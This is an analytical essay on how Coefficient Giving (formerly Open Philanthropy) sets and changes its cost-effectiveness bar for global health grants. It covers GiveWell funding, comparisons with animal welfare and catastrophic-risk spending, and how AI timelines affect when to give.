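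How much money will come is very uncertain. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) describes the total as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share of them that donors will soon give to charity, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. If each were half the expected figure, an eighth of the expected money would arrive. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than it anticipates as to be low or zero.

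The funder has made larger commitments since July but has announced no further change to the bar. Reid attributed the $3.5 billion announced on 30 November 2026 primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster. In July the funder had listed this wish third among its reasons, after the expected new money and AI.

### Why GiveWell's share changes most

A change in the bar has most effect on work that can grow without becoming much less cost-effective. Berger and Favaloro illustrated this with two imaginary malaria grantees:

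| Grantee | First $10 million | Next $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bednet charity | 1,100x | 1,000x |
| Research group developing new treatments | 2,000x | 500x |

The bednet charity can spend the second $10 million in a place with only slightly less malaria. The research group may struggle to find enough suitable scientists. At a bar of 950x, the funder would give the charity $20 million and the researchers $10 million. If the bar rose to 1,050x, the funder would halve the charity's grant and leave the researchers' unchanged.

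The 2021 formula gives a similar result. Open Philanthropy assumed that the benefits of research and advocacy grow roughly with the logarithm of spending, so doubling spending halves the good done by an additional dollar. For GiveWell's charities, doubling spending reduces the good done by an additional dollar by only 23%. Under these assumptions, doubling the bar should cut spending on research and advocacy by half and spending on GiveWell's charities by 84%.

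Bednets also show how large such programmes can be. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, co-funded by Coefficient Giving, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a little over $4,000 per death prevented, although it thinks half of the nets would have been distributed anyway.

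GiveWell's share of Coefficient Giving's money is even more sensitive to the bar because GiveWell's other donors can pay for its best opportunities, leaving Coefficient Giving to fund weaker ones closer to the bar. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that these donors would give $421 million in 2024, up from about $117 million five years earlier. They gave $307 million, which left better grants unfunded and strengthened the case for giving GiveWell more in 2026.

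| Period | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | Bar when decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $100 million | About 1,000x, in old units |
| 2021 | $300 million | About 1,000x |
| 2022 | $350 million | 1,100–1,200x |
| Three years from October 2023 | $300 million in total | Just over 2,000x |
| 2026, decided in December 2025 | $175 million | About 2,000x |
| 2026, raised in July 2026 | $1 billion | About 1,000x |
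| 2027–2028 | $3.5 billion | About 1,000x |

Annual support fell by 71% when the bar nearly doubled in 2023, and the commitment for 2026 grew almost sixfold when the bar halved that year. However, the increase to $175 million in December 2025 came mostly from the new conversion between GiveWell's scores and the funder's, rather than from a change in the bar.

GiveWell's recent experience suggests that its returns decline more steeply in the short run than the formula implies. Under the formula, lowering a bar by a quarter should make room for more than twice as much funding. GiveWell lowered its own bar by a quarter this year and expects only about $90 million of extra grants as a result, although its total for the year may approach or exceed $1 billion. Most of the programmes it funds score well above 6x. GiveWell also attributes its growth to several other changes, including a research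 team that went from 38 people to 79 in two years. Finding good grants takes staff and time, so a lower bar cannot immediately bring in all the grants the formula predicts.

### Does the bar decide what gets money?

A new bar takes effect slowly in most of the funder's own programmes. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2023 that about 75% of projected internal spending on global health and wellbeing for 2024 came from budgets the funder had promised to programme officers in earlier years. They expected the funder to make some grants over the next few years that its leadership would consider below the bar. GiveWell comes closer to ranking grants in a single list and funding them from the top down.

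Berger and Oehlsen explained that the funder hires specialists, offers them multi-year budgets to attract good candidates, and often defers to their judgement within those budgets. They expected the bar to matter most in decisions about new programmes, and later in annual budgets. Multi-year budgets suit people who need stable funding to build up a field, but after a sharp rise in the bar, older programmes can keep making grants below it while GiveWell loses money for grants that may be just as good. The funder can then equalize returns only over several years.

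Open Philanthropy also doesn't promise to fund everything above the bar. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) preferred to plan total spending. If GiveWell found $5 billion of good grants a year instead of $500 million, he would take that as a sign that Open Philanthropy's other programmes would also find more, and would expect to raise the bar.

### The burden on grantees

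Large changes in funding are difficult for GiveWell and the charities it supports. Berger's 2021 plan included a tentative $500 million for each of the next two years. GiveWell expected to find better grants later, so it told donors it would carry about $110 million into 2022. Then the market fell, and Open Philanthropy gave $350 million for 2022 and cut its support to $100 million a year in 2023.

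GiveWell faced a sizeable funding gap in 2022, and Berger felt partly responsible because he thought the two announcements had led some donors to hold back money. He still believed Open Philanthropy had been right to share its projections with GiveWell, but said it should have stressed more clearly that they were tentative.

The funder made the 2023 cut more gradually. It discussed the possible reduction with GiveWell during the year, so that GiveWell could slow its spending in advance, and then committed $300 million over three years. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they felt obligated to GiveWell and its grantees, and that they didn't want to overreact to a difference in estimated returns that might not be real. They warned that this could be the funder's last large commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, but less than three years later it committed $1 billion for a single year.

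In July 2026 Coefficient Giving called that $1 billion a one-off surge. Four months later it promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria programmes over 2027 and 2028. Grantees now have longer to plan, but they may expand to a size that only continued giving on this scale can support.

Coefficient Giving accepts this risk and would rather act on what it knows now and correct course later. It also wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included. It is offering up to $10 million to develop ideas for new global health funds, and $10 million to $50 million or more to launch them or expand existing ones. It favours funds that could eventually use at least $100 million from other donors. If the expected donors don't appear, the bar will probably have to rise again, and GiveWell's grantees are likely to face the deepest cuts.

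## Comparing global health with animal welfare and AI safety

The 1,000x bar covers only benefits to people. Bednets and lead regulation both improve health or income, so staff can convert their benefits to $CG and compare them. The scale doesn't cover improvements in hens' lives or slight reductions in the chance of human extinction, though Coefficient Giving spends heavily on both. Farm animal welfare has formally belonged to the global health and wellbeing portfolio but has had its own rough bar. Work on AI and pandemics belongs to a second portfolio, which the funder renamed from "longtermist" to "global catastrophic risks" in 2023.

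The funder divides money among these areas by worldview diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals as well as people. Each gets money according to how credible the funder finds it overall, though the funder says it has no precise formula. It thinks smaller donors, or donors convinced of one worldview, can sensibly give to a single area.

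### Separate budgets or one scale?

If a dollar does more good for hens than for people, moving it from global health to animal welfare increases the total good done, just as moving it to a better grant within one portfolio would. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same way, so Coefficient Giving accepts that in principle it should maximize expected impact and take the risk of being wrong.

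A funder that compared all causes on a single scale might still divide its money among them, because the best grants in the top cause would run out as spending grew, and grants in other causes would then be more cost-effective. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has set up a fund to give across causes, cites diminishing returns and imperfect models as reasons to diversify. It also objects to dividing money by cause, because programmes within a cause differ so much in cost-effectiveness and risk.

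Coefficient Giving justifies separate budgets mainly by claiming that the worldviews have no common measure. Someone who treats human and animal suffering as equal and someone who thinks human suffering is bad in a distinctive way disagree about what kind of thing matters, and more data on hens would not settle that disagreement. Campaigns against factory farming may look vastly better than global health work if animals matter even a little, but they are worthless if animals don't matter at all. The funder acknowledges that many philosophers would dispute its claim, and that dividing money this way fails to maximize good by any single standard. It also sees practical benefits, since staff who already work in several areas can expand one quickly when the evidence changes and apply lessons from one area in another.

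Separate budgets for animal welfare and global health still imply an exchange rate between them. Suppose the last $100 spent on animals improves conditions for 500 hens for a year, while the last $100 spent on global health buys one year of healthy life. A funder that leaves its budgets unchanged is acting as if the two were equally good. It can reply that the rate is a by-product of a compromise between outlooks and does not express its view of what a hen is worth. But outsiders can't easily criticise an unwritten rate, and Open Philanthropy's critics have complained about this.

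### Do chicken campaigns beat the bar 680 times over?

Campaigners press food companies to buy from farms that treat chickens better, for example by keeping hens out of cages. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's 2024 progress update, the researcher Vasco Grilo estimated that a dollar spent on such campaigns does as much good as averting 13.6 DALYs. The bar was then about 2,000x, or 0.02 DALYs per dollar. His estimate is 680 times that bar and 1,360 times today's.

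Grilo began with his own earlier estimate that campaigns for broilers, the chickens raised for meat, did 1,710 times as much good per dollar as the cheapest life-saving programme among GiveWell's top charities. He then made three adjustments:

- Saving a life through GiveWell's top charities had become more expensive, which made them 68.2% as cost-effective as the programme in his earlier comparison.
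- Campaigns for chickens of all kinds affected 2.73 times as many years of chicken life as campaigns for broilers alone.
- Open Philanthropy thought the remaining opportunities were about a fifth as good as the average past campaign.

1,710 ÷ 0.682 × 2.73 ÷ 5 ≈ 1,370

GiveWell's charities averted about 0.01 DALYs per dollar, and multiplying that by this ratio gives Grilo's result. The adjustments matter far less than the figure of 1,710, which depends on how much a reform improves a chicken's life and how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a human's.

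A member of the funder's communications staff replied that the best summary of its thinking was a 2023 comment by Emily Oehlsen, who then led its global health and wellbeing grantmaking. Oehlsen was responding to an essay that put the advantage of chicken campaigns at about 1,000-fold. She calculated that this made better conditions for 0.85 chickens for a year worth as much as a year of human life. The funder estimated that the value of its last dollar spent on animals was within a factor of 10 of the value of its last dollar spent on people, a gap she considered well within the margin of error.

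Good opportunities had become scarcer, which explained part of the difference. In 2016 the funder had estimated that a dollar spared more than 200 hens from cages, based on the early success of several American campaigns. By 2023 it had funded many of the strongest opportunities. But Grilo's estimate already includes this decline, so the further factor of 68 needed to reduce his 680 to 10 must come from other assumptions. Oehlsen said the funder gave animals lower moral weights than the essay did, and assumed a much narrower range between the best and worst lives a chicken can have. She was wary of publishing the numbers because the funder was so unsure of them.

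Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, once argued that helping people and helping animals were unlikely to be similarly cost-effective, because that would require the relative value of a chicken to fall in a narrow range. A reader reminded Oehlsen of this and asked whether a large gap would change Open Philanthropy's spending. She replied that Open Philanthropy didn't yet know whether it should try to equalize returns between people and animals. If it decided to do so and the gap was large, she expected it to move money after giving staff plenty of notice.

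The essay took its moral weights from research by Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for that research but did not use it, which puzzled some readers. Carl Shulman, a researcher speaking only for himself, said he did not find the weights persuasive because averages of uncertain ratios depend on which side of the ratio is held fixed, a difficulty known as the two-envelope problem.

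Suppose a chicken's welfare is equally likely to count as much as a human's or a thousandth as much. If the human's value is fixed at 1, the chicken's expected value is about 0.5. If the chicken's value is fixed at 1, the human's expected value is about 500, so the chicken is worth only about 0.002 humans. The two results differ by a factor of about 250, even though the beliefs are the same. Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed the human's value, which made a high value for small animals almost inevitable.

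Rethink Priorities replied that it had considered the problem and still thought its approach worth developing. Larger brains may make intense pain possible, but a more intelligent animal may need less pain to learn what to avoid. Rethink Priorities wanted a method that would prevent one unlikely theory, on which humans matter vastly more, from determining the result. Open Philanthropy's own weights are not much better supported, since they draw partly on work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2022 called some of his earlier figures "extremely made up".

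Shulman's objection gives more reason to doubt the size of Grilo's figure than its direction. He still favoured animal welfare over the funder's other global health and wellbeing grants at the margin, because so few other donors support it. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, a 2024 sequel to the essay Oehlsen answered, cites another critic who preferred to weight animals by their number of neurons. That critic thought animal charities did about ten times as much good as those that help people, even on that basis. All these comparisons assume that a chicken's welfare and a human's belong on one scale, which Coefficient Giving disputes.

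### Ranking longtermist grants after the 2022 pause

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with the Future Fund, a large funder of work on AI and pandemics. Many projects needed a new donor. Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had fallen, paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how far to raise its bar for them. Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, described the result in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023).

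Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They had to rank one grant above another if the funder would choose it when it could make only one of the two. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with the grantmakers' intuitions. Staff sometimes split a grant, so that its first $1 million could rank well above its second. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and the funder divided the result into tiers.

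Next, staff worked out how much they could afford to spend each year. With a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital every year would use it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would use it up in 50. They assumed that longtermist work would eventually get 30–50% of the funder's money. They compared the cost of several cut-offs and, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better, as well as tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

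About 40% of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would pass. At the new level, spending could roughly double before it was on track to use up the capital in about 20 years.

Karnofsky called this bar budget-based. In theory he preferred a value-based bar, which shares the global health bar's ideal of funding anything better than the last grant the funder would ever make. Staff would estimate how much each grant improves the long-run future per dollar, perhaps by how far it reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe. Karnofsky had tried this and had seen others try, but none of the results persuaded him to depart from what he would have decided informally. He did not consider the approach hopeless, but thought doing it well would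 take much more time, which staff could better spend finding and judging grants.

The global health bar depends on a budget too, since staff aim to spend a set share of assets each year. But staff can also say what the last dollar buys, which at 1,000x is about a hundredth of a year of healthy life. The longtermist tiers rank grants without showing how many times better one is than another, or how either compares with a bednet.

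They also gave applicants little guidance, because the funder defined the bar using particular grants that only its staff knew well. A reader connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, asked for the full list. The reader argued that global health funders are open about their bars, and that similar openness here would help founders design projects, let other donors fill gaps and allow people to criticise the rankings. Other readers worried that the public would mistake a judgement on one grant for a judgement on the whole organisation. One estimated that asking for consent would mean contacting 100 to 120 grantees, although people from two grantees, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, volunteered to have their tiers published.

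A published list might have looked more precise than it was. One reader suggested treating each grant's ranking as accurate only to within one tier, because staff had compiled the list quickly to set a budget. An error of that size could move a grant from tier 4, which the funder would normally support, to tier 5, which it would support only under some conditions. This uncertainty is a reason to publish the list with a warning and for outsiders to check it.

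### What a catastrophe grant would need to achieve

The health scale can at least show what longtermist work would have to achieve to match global health grants. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Open Philanthropy.

At a bar of 1,000x, $1 billion has to avert 10 million DALYs. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and each would lose 30 years of healthy life, for a total of 240 billion DALYs. The $1 billion would meet the bar if it cut the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000. This estimate ignores people who might otherwise be born later.

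| Cut in the chance of catastrophe from $1 billion | Expected DALYs averted | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percentage points | 96 million | 9,600x |
| 0.004 percentage points | 9.6 million | 960x |
| 0.0004 percentage points | 0.96 million | 96x |

The requirement looks modest. *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord that a reader of the 2024 update cited, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 10%. If all of that risk took the form of the catastrophe above, $1 billion would need to remove only 1/2,400 of it.

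But nobody can measure such a change. If a programme reduces a risk from 10% to 9.996%, the world will almost certainly turn out the same with or without it. A funder that backs 50 drug projects, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect about five to succeed, and can learn from the result whether its estimates were roughly right. It can't check its estimates of extinction risk this way, because the century happens only once. Staff can test whether a safety technique works on current AI models, but they have to guess how much it lowers the chance of extinction. Two careful people could choose the top and bottom rows of the table and get answers that differ by a factor of 100, and no observation would show who was closer.

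An AI safety grant could even increase the risk it was supposed to reduce, for example by setting back regulation. Organised opposition to AI safety regulation grew in 2024, and Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wondered whether safety advocates had helped to provoke it by overstepping.

Including future generations makes the required risk reduction smaller but no easier to verify. If the stakes are 100 times as large, $1 billion has to cut the risk by only 0.00004 percentage points. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger how the organisation differed from the Gates Foundation. Berger used the general form of this argument, recalling that the organisation had taken up AI safety early because a very large outcome justified attention even at a low probability. That is a good reason to investigate a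 risk, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to spend $50 million or $5 billion.

### How AI affects the global health bar

When Coefficient Giving halved its global health bar in July 2026, it gave the possibility of transformative AI as a secondary reason to spend sooner. If people manage the technology safely, it could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid.

On the income scale, a dollar for someone on $500 a year counts as $CG 100. If AI raised that person's income to $5,000, a dollar would count as only $CG 10. Money invested at 7% doubles in about ten years, so a donor who waited that long would do $CG 20 of good for each dollar originally set aside if incomes rose this much, or $CG 200 if they stayed at $500. A donor who gave at once would do $CG 100. With no other reason to hurry, giving now would do more expected good only if the chance of such a rise within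 ten years were above about 56%. The funder has other reasons to hurry, including the money it expects from new donors, so spending sooner can still be better if the chance is smaller.

According to the July announcement, Berger and Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. It isn't clear from the announcement which of them expects it sooner. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that for several years he had half expected AI progress to slow, but that people who predicted fast progress had proved much more accurate than he had. He now saw continued rapid progress as the default.

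Berger and Reid also differ about GiveWell. Berger thinks its grants, which are safer and better evidenced than the funder's bets on research and policy, provide a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification. GiveWell could therefore deserve somewhat more money, in his view, than its scores alone would justify. Reid thinks the comparison with the bar already captures those advantages.

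Wealth from AI companies may lower the bar further. Smith reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. But AI safety competes with global health for the same donors' money, which raises the bar, as it did in 2023.

### Who gets the money

Through 2022, roughly 70% of Open Philanthropy's money went to global health and wellbeing, including farm animals, and 30% went to longtermist work. Late that year, its staff began reviewing the split. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that they had decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks but aimed to roughly double spending on them over the next few years, if they could find enough good grants.

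The collapse of the Future Fund was a large part of the case for moving money to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and its collapse more than halved the money expected for the field. With logarithmic returns, that more than doubles the good done by the next dollar. The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets also favoured catastrophic risks, because more of the global health grants were close to their bar and would be excluded by a small rise in it. Both arguments can be used to decide which way to shift an existing split without estimating how much a grant reduces the chance of extinction, but they do not establish whether that split was right.

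In 2024 a staff member told a reader who thought the AI safety budget was far too small that the main obstacle to spending more was a shortage of people to make the grants. Berger later judged that the funder had expanded its technical AI safety work too slowly. Grants for that work then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, about 15% of the roughly $1 billion that the funder directed that year. The $157 million excludes grants for AI policy and pandemic preparedness.

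Global health grantmaking has grown even faster in 2026. By September the funder was on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to Smith. If that includes the whole $1 billion set aside for GiveWell's recommendations, those recommendations account for half the total.

The split depends on donors as well as on staff judgements about worldviews. Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions about their own money, and in 2025 other donors supplied more than $200 million, often for causes those donors had already chosen. In 2024 Berger expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026. If the funder ran out of good new grants in catastrophic risks, it would have to lower its bar there or move the money to another portfolio, and he said it had not decided which.
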